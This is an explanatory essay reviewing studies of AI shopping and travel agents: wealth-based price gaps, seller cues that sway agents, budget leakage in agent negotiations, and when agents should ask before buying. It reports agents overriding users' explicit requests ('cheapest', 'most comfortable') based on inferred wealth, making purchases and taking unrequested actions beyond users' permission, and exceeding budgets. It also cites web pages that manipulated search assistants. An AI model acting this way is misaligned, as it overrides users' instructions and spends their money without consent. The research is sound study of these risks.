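An agent that spends more for wealthy users than for poor ones may be personalizing well, since people with more money often pay more for comfort. View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a travel writer's response to a related study, argues that a richer flyer may well want the more expensive airline, and that the cheapest ticket isn't always the best.

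The research on travel time partly supports this. If an hour is worth a quarter of a traveler's after-tax hourly wage, a direct flight that saves three hours is worth an extra $75 to someone who takes home $100 an hour and about $11 to someone who takes home $15. An agent that recommended the same flights to both would serve one of them badly. Wealthy users in the study did tend to get direct flights, better cabins and premium airlines, so they weren't just paying more for the same thing. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that the gap alone doesn't show whether anyone is worse off.

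The defence is weaker for insurance. Wealthy users tended to get plans with lower deductibles, the amounts patients pay before the insurer contributes. But wealthy people have less need for a low deductible, because they can afford an unexpected $5,000 bill that could ruin someone with no savings. An agent with evidence that a user was rich could reasonably have recommended a cheaper plan with a high deductible.

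In *Et Tu, Brute?*, wealthy users looking for doctoral programmes tended to get higher-ranked universities, and poor users got fully funded places. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) also found this pattern. The universities that a Mistral model recommended had a 41% lower reputation score for users it inferred to be lower-class than for those it inferred to be upper-class. A traveller can easily look up a better flight, but an applicant who never hears of a suitable programme may not discover that it offers scholarships.

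Wealth is only a rough guide to what an individual wants. Some millionaires fly economy, and some students save for months to avoid it. Models also tend to infer too much from information about a user. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tested 12 models with 150 invented users and found that 35% to 49% of each model's personalized claims went beyond the evidence.

A user can avoid much of this guesswork by stating her preference, which a tax return does not show. The shopping agents in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), for example, receive descriptions such as "The user is on a tight budget" or "The user is willing to pay more for a better product".

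The defence fits some models better than others. *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, an earlier study by Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), asked 23 models to recommend either a cheap flight or one at about twice the price from an airline that paid the agent's owner commission. The models' instructions encouraged them to favour that airline but didn't require it. On average, the models recommended the more expensive flight to 64.1% of users whose requests suggested high status and 48.6% of those whose requests suggested low status. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 74% and 27%.

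In Wu and colleagues' study, Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the expensive flight only two percentage points more often to high-status users, whereas its successor had the largest gap in the Alex experiment. Either the change of version or the difference in flights could explain this. The expensive flight in Wu and colleagues' study offered little beyond a different airline, while the expensive flights to Chicago were often direct or in a better cabin. Claude may recommend expensive flights to wealthy users mainly when the extra money buys some comfort, as the defence requires. Gemini 3 Pro seems to have recommended the higher price simply because the user was wealthy.

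### When the user asks for the cheapest flight

The defence applies only when the user has left the choice open. If she asks for the cheapest flight, her wealth no longer matters, because she has said what she wants.

When users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash's recommendations averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poor ones. That $208 gap is larger than its $177 average across all four goals, so asking for the cheapest flight seems not to have protected wealthy users. The gap was much smaller for the other two models with published figures, at $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. Claude's average gap across the four goals was about ten times its $20 gap here, so it apparently used wealth most when it was free to choose and mostly stopped when given an instruction.

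The $20 gaps may not be disobedience. The agent must list five flights, and only one can be the cheapest. If an agent put the $91 ticket first for everyone and gave wealthy users one alternative that cost $100 more, the gap would be $20, and wealthy users could still choose the cheapest ticket.

A single expensive ticket can't explain Gemini's average of $336 across five flights. Even if one of the five were the most expensive ticket in the catalogue, at $883, the other four would still average about $200. In one run that Priyanshu and colleagues describe, the user asked for the most affordable fare. Without user data, the agent recommended a $91 economy ticket. Given the same request and access to three emails about finance, it recommended a $601 business-class ticket.

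Users often say "cheapest" loosely, as the traveller with the long layover on her way to Washington did. Protecting them from bad itineraries would justify a small premium, perhaps the $75 that three hours are worth to a well-paid traveller, but not the average premium of $208. An agent that suspects a user doesn't literally want the cheapest ticket can also list it first and explain what a better one would cost. The models rarely mentioned such a trade-off, and mostly recommended the expensive flight without comment.

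An explicit price limit worked better than the word "cheapest". With a limit of $200 for flights, the gap was close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that models interpret "cheapest" relative to what they infer the user can afford, whereas a number leaves no room for interpretation. But some of the improvement is automatic, because the catalogue starts at $91, so the average prices of two lists that stay within the limit can't differ by more than $109. Setting a useful limit also requires some idea of what flights cost, which the user may have wanted the agent to find out.

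Agents can also override poor users' instructions. When these users asked for the most comfortable flight, the agents recommended more expensive flights than usual, but still cheaper ones than they recommended to wealthy users who made the same request. Someone who has saved up for one comfortable trip may get a worse seat because her tax return shows a low income.

Research on assistants that store information about their users suggests that a profile might outweigh a request because models give too much attention to stored information. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), people ignored irrelevant stored preferences 86% of the time in one version of the test, while models did so only 6% to 38% of the time. When a user asked for a gift for a cat, for instance, her stored liking for lively reunions led the model towards party themes. More capable models sometimes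 did worse, which resembles the larger gaps in larger models. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that models gave more attention to stored memories than to the user's question, even after adjusting for length. Attention scores are an imperfect guide to what determines an answer, so this is only a possible cause.

### Invented inboxes and imaginary purchases

These gaps may differ in size for ordinary users. All 32 users in the study are either rich or struggling. A real inbox contains thousands of messages, most of them unrelated to wealth, and an agent looking for a flight may never open the revealing ones. The agents also weren't told not to profile the user, and the user couldn't reply to ask for something cheaper.

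OpenAI said the version tested differs from its consumer shopping product, according to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds*, which draws on a Bloomberg report. Anthropic and Google did not respond to Bloomberg. The study has not been peer reviewed, but Priyanshu and colleagues have released their code and prompts, so anyone, including the companies, could repeat it on a finished product.

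Niloofar Mireshghallah, one of the researchers, argues in Science X's *Some AI agents use personal information to upsell wealthier individuals* that access to her inbox shouldn't allow an assistant to override her spending priorities. This objection applies whether or not the user ends up worse off. A wealthy traveller might enjoy a business-class seat and still object to her assistant using her tax return to choose it.

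Nobody in the study bought a ticket, so the cost to users is unknown. A list of five flights leaves the decision to the user, but an agent buying on the user's behalf has to pick one. If it bought the first flight on the list and that was always the cheapest, a gap in the average price of the listed flights would cost users nothing. The loss could be several hundred dollars if the agent instead bought whichever flight seemed to suit a rich person. Measuring the loss would require recording which ticket the agent buys and asking real users whether they would have paid for it.

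## Sellers' influence and bargaining between agents

In the flight study, the price gaps came from the user's own agent. Sellers can also adapt to agents, so an unreliable valuation can cost the user more than you would expect from its average error.

Suppose a pair of headphones is worth $100 to Clara, but the most her delegate will pay depends on how the seller describes them. Across descriptions, the delegate's limit follows a normal distribution with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $10. If sellers write without the delegate in mind, Clara sometimes overpays and sometimes misses a purchase she would have wanted, but the limit is right on average. If one seller instead writes ten descriptions, tests them on the model the delegate uses and publishes the one that produces the highest limit, Clara will tend to overpay. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average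 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so this seller can charge about $115. With a hundred descriptions, the seller can charge about $125.

Any seller who can buy access to the same model can run such a test, and wording can have a large effect, as the description of the hotel club did. Because the seller can then choose the version that works best, an average over many wordings, or over both orders of the options, would understate what Clara pays.

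### What one sentence is worth to a seller

In the ABxLab experiments, published as *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, changes to prices, ratings, product order and short persuasive texts could all shift agents' choices in large and predictable ways. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) point out that most such research reports how often agents choose the product that a persuasive text promotes. Once a model picks that product every time, the rate can't rise further, so it can't show how much more the seller could have charged.

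They therefore measured the effect in money. They showed each model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added one sentence, the cue, to one of the descriptions. They then raised that product's price in steps, up to 26% above the other's. A cue's price-equivalent is the premium at which the model chooses the product with the cue half the time, the same halfway point that defines the price of inconvenience. They used twelve pairs of products, six of headphones and six of coffee machines. Each cue appeared equally often on each product and in each position.

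The main audit has 113,472 trials on seven models, and the researchers collected its core results in July 2026. They tested an eighth model, Amazon's Nova Pro, but dropped it because it often failed to answer. They also tested Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for each option instead of text. The table shows price-equivalents for headphones, in percent of the price, for Jev and five of the seven models in the main audit.

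| Cue | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 customers chose it | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Best-seller, over 10,000 customers | 12.9 | 10.4 | 1.8 | 9.8 | 13.4 | 2.0 |
| Number one best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 8.7 | 15.1 | 15.4 |
| Audio experts recommend it | 19.8 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 14.0 | 1.5 |
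| Only a few left in stock | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0 or less | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| 9 in 10 buyers keep it (other product: 1 in 10 returns it) | 22.3 | 1.6 | 7.6 | 9.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At equal prices, GPT-4o always chose the product described as a best-seller with 10,000 customers. It also chose a product 99% of the time when the only added detail was that each unit has a printed serial number. The two cues differed much more in the price premium they offset, which was 2.0% for the serial number and 12.9% for the best-seller claim, or about $17 on a $130 pair.

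Some of these premiums may be reasonable. A genuine expert recommendation is worth something to a buyer, and GPT-4o's premium depended on whether the experts were relevant. For a coffee machine, the premium was 1.9% for a recommendation from audio experts and 21.6% for one from coffee experts. The premium in the last row of the table is much harder to defend, because both sentences describe the same return rate. A user whose delegate runs on GPT-4o could pay 22% more because a seller described that rate in positive terms.

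The researchers also simulated a seller who tests several descriptions. For each of five pairs of headphones, they scored nine cues, picked the best one and measured it again. The chosen cues had an average price-equivalent of about 22%, compared with about 9% for all nine. A seller might gain even more by combining cues, since the effects of different types seemed to add up, though the test could have missed moderate interactions. Being listed first also had a price-equivalent of 1% for GPT-4o, 14% for GPT-4o mini and more than 80% for Llama 3.1 8B.

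Buecheler and colleagues decline to call these figures willingness to pay. One reason is that a price-equivalent combines two things. If δ is the cue's pull, λ is the model's sensitivity to price and g is the premium, their simplest model gives

P(chooses the product with the cue) = F(δ − λg)

where F is an increasing function with F(0) = ½. The model is evenly split when g = δ / λ, so a high figure can come from a strong cue or from a model that hardly responds to price. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing the best-seller at more than double the other product's price. But it also chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when the difference was 10%, so its problem is mostly indifference to price. The hotel studies' values are ratios of this kind too, so they have the same ambiguity.

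A willingness to pay has to be someone's, but the prompts mention only "a customer", with no budget or tastes and nothing at stake. A model might also take a higher price as a sign of quality. Whether a model is willing to pay more or ignores prices doesn't change what a user pays, but it does affect the remedy. A model that ignores prices will overpay even when no seller is trying to influence it, so removing persuasive sentences wouldn't be enough.

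The percentages are approximate. Rephrasing the shopping request moved some of GPT-4o's figures by up to eight percentage points, and results varied between products. Claude Sonnet 4.6's 1.8% for the best-seller claim comes from pooling all six pairs of headphones, while the median for individual pairs was 10.0%. The study did not test people, so it can't show whether models are easier to influence than shoppers.

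### What an agent's questions reveal

A seller who can estimate the most a user would pay can charge just under that amount without having to persuade her. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) tested whether a user's agent reveals this information. A buyer agent discussed wireless headphones with a seller agent for up to four turns each, and a third agent then read the conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay. Claude Haiku 4.5 played all three roles.

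In half of the 720 conversations, the buyer agent received a description of its user but no budget. One user was a consultant who needed headphones for long flights. The researchers had privately assigned a willingness to pay to each of the six descriptions. In the other half of the conversations, the agent received no description, only one of those amounts as a budget to keep strictly confidential.

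| Willingness to pay | Average estimate, agent with a description | Average estimate, agent with a secret budget |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $155 |
| $150 | $163 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $185 |
| $300 | $377 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $222 |

Each extra dollar of willingness to pay raised the estimate by about a dollar when the agent was given a description of the user, but by only 21 cents when it was given a secret budget. Alavi and Nozari attribute the difference to "role coherence", meaning that an agent reveals the user's budget by representing the user faithfully. For example, an agent representing a student raises concerns about a $40 difference in price, while one representing an audiophile asks about lossless sound.

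Alavi and Nozari did not measure a loss, because the seller never used the estimates to set a price. For a rough calculation of the possible loss, suppose each of the table's six rows is one buyer, and all six want the same headphones. A seller who must charge everyone the same price can take in at most $600, for instance by selling to four of them at $150. Those four buyers are $550 better off in total. If the seller charges each buyer 70% of the average estimate based on her description, five of them buy, the seller takes in about $990, and the buyers' total gain falls to about $260. The audiophile loses most, while the $100 buyer, who would have gone without at $150, gets a pair for $73.

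Real sellers would probably gain less, because individual estimates were off by $48 on average and a buyer can go to another shop. The researchers also chose the amounts themselves, so the experiment shows that one copy of Claude can recognize the type of customer another copy is portraying. Real consultants differ in what they would pay for headphones, and their agents' conversations may reveal less about them.

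Removing every mention of the user's job, hobbies and possessions from the transcripts barely helped. Estimates still rose by 93 cents per dollar because the agent's questions and reactions to prices remained. Removing financial language from the descriptions before the conversations reduced the rise to 85 cents. Alavi and Nozari propose three stronger remedies but did not test them: an intermediary that turns the description into a generic request, descriptions that change between sessions, and pooling buyers so that a seller can't link a conversation to a person.

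They also argue that no instruction to the agent can solve the problem. Their experiment doesn't establish that, since they never told an agent with a description to behave like an ordinary shopper. The secret-budget results suggest that a user can partly protect herself by giving a number and leaving out her life story, but her agent will then know less about what she wants.

### Buyer agents against seller agents

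Agents can also bargain over the price. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate with each other over cars, electronics and homes. The buyer agent knew the retail price and had a budget, which it was told to stay within and to reveal only if necessary. The seller agent knew both the retail price and the wholesale cost. Budgets ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, the right decision was to walk away.

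Of the nine models tested, all now old, Qwen2.5 7B exceeded its budget most often, in 11.8% of cases, followed by GPT-3.5 (6.3%) and Qwen2.5 14B (4.8%). The rates for o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek-R1 were between 0.4% and 3.0%. No model overspent when the budget was at or above the retail price, so these averages understate the risk for users who can't afford the retail price.

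Agents with generous budgets tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it was affordable, and average discounts were up to nine percentage points smaller with high budgets than with low ones. Part of that gap is automatic, because any deal within a very low budget must include a large discount. But some agents with high budgets paid more than the retail price, often after revealing their budget when the seller asked.

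Zhu and colleagues compared strong and weak models using 39 negotiations that ended in a deal for every pairing. When DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, the buyer got an average discount of 6.1%. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, the discount fell to 3.0%, so the user would pay about $6 more for a $200 pair of headphones. When GPT-3.5 sold to DeepSeek-R1, the discount rose to 17.4%. The average payment was 1% to 2% higher with weak buyers and 7% to 14% lower with weak sellers, but it was over $1.2 million, so those percentages mostly describe home sales.

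More recent studies also find large gaps between models, but a more capable model isn't always the better negotiator. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied supply-chain bargaining and found that GPT-4o mini earned the buyer significantly more than GPT-5.2 did when the product's retail price was high, because GPT-5.2 agreed to deals that left more for the seller. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models run a simulated business for a year and scored how much of the bargaining range they kept when dealing with suppliers. Accepting the first quote would have scored 0.50. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 0.811, and Kimi K2.6 scored lowest, at 0.596.

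Training a model specifically to bargain seems to matter more than general ability. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-30B, as a buyer. When it reached a deal, it captured 84% of the available gain, compared with 44% for GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) trained the same base model as a seller. It did well on both the share of deals it closed and its profit per deal, whereas general-purpose models usually did well on one by doing worse on the other.

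Bargaining between agents probably favours merchants, because a shop that makes thousands of sales can afford to train its own negotiator, while most users will rely on a general assistant. Even without such training, models may bargain better as sellers. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), 12 of 13 models captured more of the gain as the seller than as the buyer, though they closed slightly fewer deals in that role.

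All of these losses occurred in simulations, so no customer lost real money. The closest to real losses are the worse deals that Anthropic's employees got from the weaker model and the smaller bonuses that participants earned from poor negotiations in the used-car experiment by Imas and colleagues. Buecheler and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr in which specially written web pages made commercial search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit competitors'. That study doesn't measure how much money customers have lost this way.

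### Take it or leave it

Negotiations often end with a final offer that the delegate must accept or refuse. Economists study this decision with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing.

If a delegate aims only to get the most money from the current deal, it should accept $1 out of $10, because $1 is better than nothing. But a proposer who knows this will never offer more than $1. If the proposer knows that the delegate refuses anything under $4, the best offer is $4. Accepting low offers therefore makes sense in a single anonymous deal but loses money once sellers expect it. Sellers could easily find out whether a popular model accepts low offers, because every copy is likely to behave in much the same way.

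*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) found that early models differed greatly in how they responded to offers to split money. The largest, labelled LM-5, almost always accepted half or more of the money and rarely accepted a tenth or less, much as people do. Smaller models accepted equally often whatever the offer, so a proposer would have had no reason to offer them more than the minimum.

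In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six more recent models play both proposer and responder, with stakes from $10 to $10,000. They expected a model that maximizes its own payoff to offer almost nothing and accept almost anything, and a human-like model to make fairer offers and refuse low ones. People offer slightly more than 40% on average, and their most common offer is an even split. The study found both patterns, along with a third in which the proposer gives away well over half.

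The first column of figures below shows each model's average offer across all versions of the game. The other two columns are calculated from the researchers' regression for a $10 stake, with the model advising a user on what to offer.

| Model | Average offer | Advising a user who faces an AI | Advising a user who faces a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 1% | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 34% | about 0% |
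| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 17% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 10% | 25% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 70% | 71% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 82% | 83% |

Both extremes are bad for a user dealing with a person. If she followed GPT-5 mini's advice and offered 30 cents out of $10, the other player would probably refuse and she would get nothing. If she followed Llama 3.2 3B's advice, she would almost certainly get a deal but keep less than $2. She would very likely keep $5 if she offered an even split.

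According to Araujo and Uhlig, the models that gave away more than half did so because of the risk of refusal. That explanation may not apply to every generous model. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) compared ten models' offers in the ultimatum game with their offers in a game where the other player can't refuse. Only five offered more when refusal was possible. The other five seem not to have accounted for refusal, the main difference between the two games.

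Delegates have bargained well when they didn't have to work out what their users wanted. In *Choose Your Agent*, groups of three people traded coloured chips, and the experimenters told each player how much each colour was worth to that player. Groups did best when an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash could trade for them, because people who got its proposals as advice often changed or ignored them. Its proposed trades also helped the other side, and players who weren't using it gained 21.6% more. A delegate shopping for Clara has a harder task, because nobody has told it that the headphones are worth $100 to her.

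## What people delegate, and when an agent should ask first

People would incur the losses in these experiments only if they let a model act for them, and in 2025 few did so with their finances. *From Information to Delegation* (Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million messages that 6,304 people in the United States and India sent to ChatGPT and Gemini between August and October 2025. The researchers split the messages into single-topic conversations, selected those about financial services, and trained a classifier to label what each user wanted from the model.

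| What the user wanted | Example | US | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | This year's tax-free savings allowance | 63.5% | 72.1% |
| Help with a decision | The best mortgage for the user | 58.6% | 49.7% |
| An action | Cancelling a subscription | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because one conversation can have several labels. Half of the American users and 44% of the Indian ones had at least one financial conversation, so people weren't avoiding the subject. But only about 45 of some 15,000 American conversations and 13 of some 13,000 Indian ones asked the model to act. Nearly all of these gave the model exact instructions. Requests that left the choice to the model, such as finding the best savings account and moving the money there, round to zero in both countries.

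Assistants in 2025 could do little with a user's bank account, which presumably explains much of why so few people asked them to act. The classifier may also have missed some requests, because real examples were so rare that Bilal and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write 82% to 96% of the training examples for each action category. Even if the classifier missed nine out of ten, requests for action would still make up only 3% of American financial conversations.

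The sample is not representative of either country. The data company MeasureProtocol recruited volunteers and paid them for their chat histories, and 58% of the Americans and 89% of the Indians were aged 18 to 34. All the researchers work at Stripe Partners, a consultancy. Their paper advises financial institutions that customers currently want support with decisions more than autonomous agents, and this advice deserves more caution than the counts. The study covers banking, investments, insurance and similar services, so it would probably miss a request to book a hotel room.

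But a model can affect how people spend money without making payments itself. In more than half of the American conversations, people asked for help with a decision, and a model that overvalues comfort or caution can influence those decisions too.

### What people say they would hand over

Surveys suggest that people would delegate more than they do now. For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues asked 289 American adults how much of various tasks they would want an AI system to do if it could do everything. Each person rated one task from each of nine areas of life, on a scale from 0 (none of it) to 4 (all of it). The average rating was highest for travel (2.40) and lowest for mental health (1.51), with personal finance at 2.07. People wanted to hand over the whole task in 21% of the travel ratings and 17% of the finance ratings.

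The finance tasks covered things like budgets, subscriptions and credit scores, and none was a purchase. The task closest to a purchase was booking flights and hotels, which the survey grouped with writing packing lists and tracking lost luggage. Tasks averaged fewer than 60 ratings each, too few to say much about bookings alone.

Many people might accept an agent that does the work but stops before committing them. One respondent wanted a scheduling agent to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues call this bounded autonomy and describe it as a recurring preference. But in their count of usable written answers about how the AI should do the task, only 8.8% explicitly kept a right to review, approve or decide, while 48% asked the AI to act or produce the result itself. Some respondents may have taken approval for granted, since the question didn't mention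 it.

The gap between wanting an agent's help and letting it act alone looks wider for shopping. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, cite an Accenture survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let an agent complete the purchase on its own.

People also judge how a delegate treats others. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 1,153 people in the UK to rate eleven ways of splitting £10 between one player and another who couldn't refuse. Some read that a person had chosen the split, and others that the person had left the choice to a language model. Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common answer, so the ratings measure what people think others find acceptable. Both groups rated an even split highest, but eight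 of the eleven splits, including the even one, got lower ratings when a model had chosen them. This suggests that people objected to the model making the decision as well as to stingy offers.

In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated refusals in the ultimatum game and did not find them significantly less appropriate when a model made them on someone's behalf. People may therefore be more willing to accept an agent that turns down poor offers than one that decides how much another person gets. The experiments involve strangers dividing a windfall, so they are less informative about buying headphones, where nobody expects the shop and the customer to split the gain evenly.

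People's stated willingness to delegate is probably a reasonable guide to which tasks they will delegate first. It is a weaker guide to how much they will delegate, because respondents imagine an agent they have never seen fail. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, people who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task. Experience may increase willingness, or people who were already more willing may have tried AI first.

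People's stated willingness to delegate also predicts their individual decisions imperfectly. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people said how they wanted a simulated agent to handle several examples, then supervised it through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Among those who approved or denied each action, about 75% of outcomes matched the answers they had given only minutes earlier.

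### Why liking is not permission

Suppose an agent knows that a shopper dislikes stiff, narrow shoes, and finds a discounted pair of wide trainers. She would probably like them, but that doesn't settle whether the agent should buy them without asking. Shimizu and colleagues, who work at the research arm of the Japanese fashion retailer ZOZO, identify four other considerations:

- whether the product information answers her main concern, such as fit
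- whether she can return the shoes
- how the price compares with her limit
- whether there is real time pressure

To test these, they built shopping cases from real Amazon customers' reviews and hotel cases from Booking.com guests' reviews. They began with a case in which everything favoured buying, then usually changed one detail at a time. Fifteen people played the customer and chose how far the agent could go: don't buy, confirm first, or buy automatically.

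Even when everything favoured the purchase, in 37 of 63 answers people did not let the agent buy automatically. In 33 of those, they wanted it to confirm first. An agent that bought every good match would therefore overstep many people's limits, even if it judged their taste correctly.

Sixteen models faced similar cases. The models were told that the user had delegated the purchase and didn't want to be disturbed unless necessary, which encouraged them to buy. On average, they bought 89% of the items that the prompt described as a poor match for the user's taste. They also made purchases on weak evidence. In 60% of these, the model had recorded that the evidence was missing or conflicting, so better reading of product pages would not have prevented the purchase.

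How often the models held back on weak evidence depended heavily on the wording of the user's standing instruction. They almost always held back when told to buy only if certain, but only about 60% of the time when told to just buy the best match. With the second instruction, GPT-5.5, GPT-5 and the Gemini models still nearly always held back, while GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini almost never did.

### Learning one person's limits

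The fifteen people often disagreed with each other, but each person's answers followed a pattern. Shimizu and colleagues described every case by its details and fitted a separate logit model to each person's answers. After being fitted to 30 to 40 answers, a model correctly predicted whether that person would allow an automatic purchase in a median of 79% of their other cases, with a range of 61% to 93% across people.

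Part of that accuracy is easy to achieve. People allowed automatic purchases in only 25% of the fashion cases, so an agent that always asked first would be right about 75% of the time. The personal models in the paper's main comparison were right in 81% to 86% of those cases. They were more useful for hotels, where people allowed automatic booking half the time and the models were right in about 80% of cases.

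These scores beat the best off-the-shelf alternative. For each person, the researchers picked the best of 80 combinations of model and standing instruction, which scored 74% on fashion and 64% on hotels. Telling an agent to be bolder changes how often it buys, but gives it no information about which purchases this user would want to check.

When the personal models predicted that a person would allow an automatic purchase, they were right only 63% to 65% of the time. An agent that acted on these predictions with a user's saved card would make more than a third of its automatic purchases without the user's permission.

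What a person lets an agent do in one domain may also reveal little about what they would allow in another. One member of the research team answered all 270 cases. A model trained on that person's answers in one domain was right 83% to 91% of the time in the same domain but only 31% to 32% of the time in the other, about the same as guessing among three answers. This is only one person, but it suggests that an agent shouldn't assume a user who lets it book hotels without asking also wants it to buy shoes without asking.

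An agent also has to follow what it learns about a person's preferences. Shimizu and colleagues turned each person's pattern into a short list of rules, such as confirming before any final sale, and added it to the models' instructions. This lowered the rate of unauthorized purchases for every model, by an average of 35 percentage points. GPT-5-mini's rate fell from 74% to 20%. But the models also missed 36% of the purchases that the person would have allowed, up from 15%. The rules came from the same cases that the models then faced, so they would probably work less well on new purchases.

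The participants were also role-playing, so nobody had to live with an unwanted purchase. None of them answered the same case twice, so we don't know how much of the remaining error comes from people changing their minds.

### When a question is worth the interruption

A simple rule can balance unwanted purchases against unnecessary questions. Let p be the probability that the agent's choice is wrong, L the average loss if it is, and c the cost of interrupting the user. The agent should ask when

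p × L > c

Clara's time is worth €15 an hour, so a question that takes her 30 seconds to answer costs her about €0.13. Suppose her agent is 90% sure which of two phone chargers she wants, and the wrong one would cost her €1. The expected loss from buying without asking is €0.10, which is less than the cost of asking, so the agent should buy. If it is equally sure about a non-refundable hotel room and a mistake would cost her €40, the expected loss is €4 and it should ask.

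Estimating p is the hard part. In the waiting-room example, GPT-4o's choices cost Ana less than a cent per offer and Clara €2.34, so under the rule it would act for Ana and ask Clara. But to tell the two users apart, it would already have to know most of what it would need to ask.

A second model can partly make up for an agent's lack of caution. Shimizu and colleagues had a small model check each proposed purchase, seeing only the product information and the shopper's main concern. If the information didn't address that concern, the agent had to confirm with the shopper. This check stopped every purchase based on weak evidence. Under the most permissive instruction, it required 181 confirmations, compared with 657 if the agent had always confirmed. The researchers had removed or altered the relevant evidence themselves, which probably made the gaps easier to spot than they would be on a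 real shop's website.

The rule also assumes that the user answers correctly. If her answers prevent only a share s of the expected loss, asking is worthwhile when

s × p × L > c

Yan's experiment shows how low s might be. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as adding $12 travel insurance or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested. One group of participants approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and sent the rest to the user to decide. People in the third group wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

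| Who decided | Requests per person | Approved the insurance when asked | Approved the lounge pass when asked | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User, for every action | 18.0 | 35% | 32% | 60% |
| Model first, then user | 10.0 | 50% | 39% | 54% |
| User's standing rules | 10.9 | 61% | 61% | 40% |

People left most decisions open in their standing rules, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, including 31 of the 35 about spending. When the agent asked, they usually said yes. Users in this group had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through.

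Some travellers want insurance, so not all of these approvals were mistakes. The money was imaginary. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the group that decided every action was statistically reliable. Yan also added people to the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment, which weakens the comparison.

Yan cites warnings from other research that frequent approval requests lead people to approve without reading. Yan's own results don't show this, since the people who got the most requests approved the fewest actions they hadn't asked for. But sessions averaged only 11 minutes, which is probably too short for the habit to develop. People who decided every action spent about eight seconds on each, which would be worth €0.03 of Clara's time. Thirty seconds allows time for her to read the details and return to what she was doing, but an agent can't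 assume she will read them.

### Small losses that add up

Suppose Clara's agent makes 300 small decisions a year, and each one leaves her €0.40 worse off. No single loss is worth a complaint, but together they cost her €120 a year. The median respondent in Wheeler and colleagues' survey would pay $5 a month, or $60 a year, for an automated version of a personal finance task. Clara could lose more through her agent's choices than she would knowingly pay for the service.

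Asking her about all 300 decisions would take two and a half hours of her time, worth €37.50. If her answers prevented every loss, she would come out €82.50 ahead. In Yan's experiment, 39% of people with an "ask" rule turned down the insurance. If her answers prevented that share of the losses, she would come out €9.30 ahead. Below about 31%, the questions would cost her more than they saved.

Judging each decision separately can also make an agent ask too little. If the expected loss is €0.05 per decision, less than the €0.13 cost of a question, the agent never asks, and Clara loses €15 a year. If one question about what she values could halve those losses, it would save her €7.50 in the first year. An agent should therefore count all the future decisions an answer will improve, which means asking more in its first weeks and less later.

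The 30 to 40 answers in Shimizu and colleagues' experiment would take Clara 15 to 20 minutes at 30 seconds each, or €3.75 to €5 of her time. That is reasonable for groceries she orders every week, but less so for hotels if she books one a year, especially if she has to answer separate questions for each kind of purchase.

### Caps, approvals, histories and refunds

Common safeguards address different losses, and none of them covers everything.

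| Safeguard | What it limits | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | The size of a single bad purchase, or of a month's spending | Poor value below the cap |
| Approval step | Mistakes that the user can see and takes time to check | Careless approvals, and better options she never saw |
| Learned history | Repeated mistakes about her own tastes and limits | New kinds of purchase, and past choices she regrets |
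| Refund | Visible mistakes that the seller can reverse | Lost time, and losses too small to claim |

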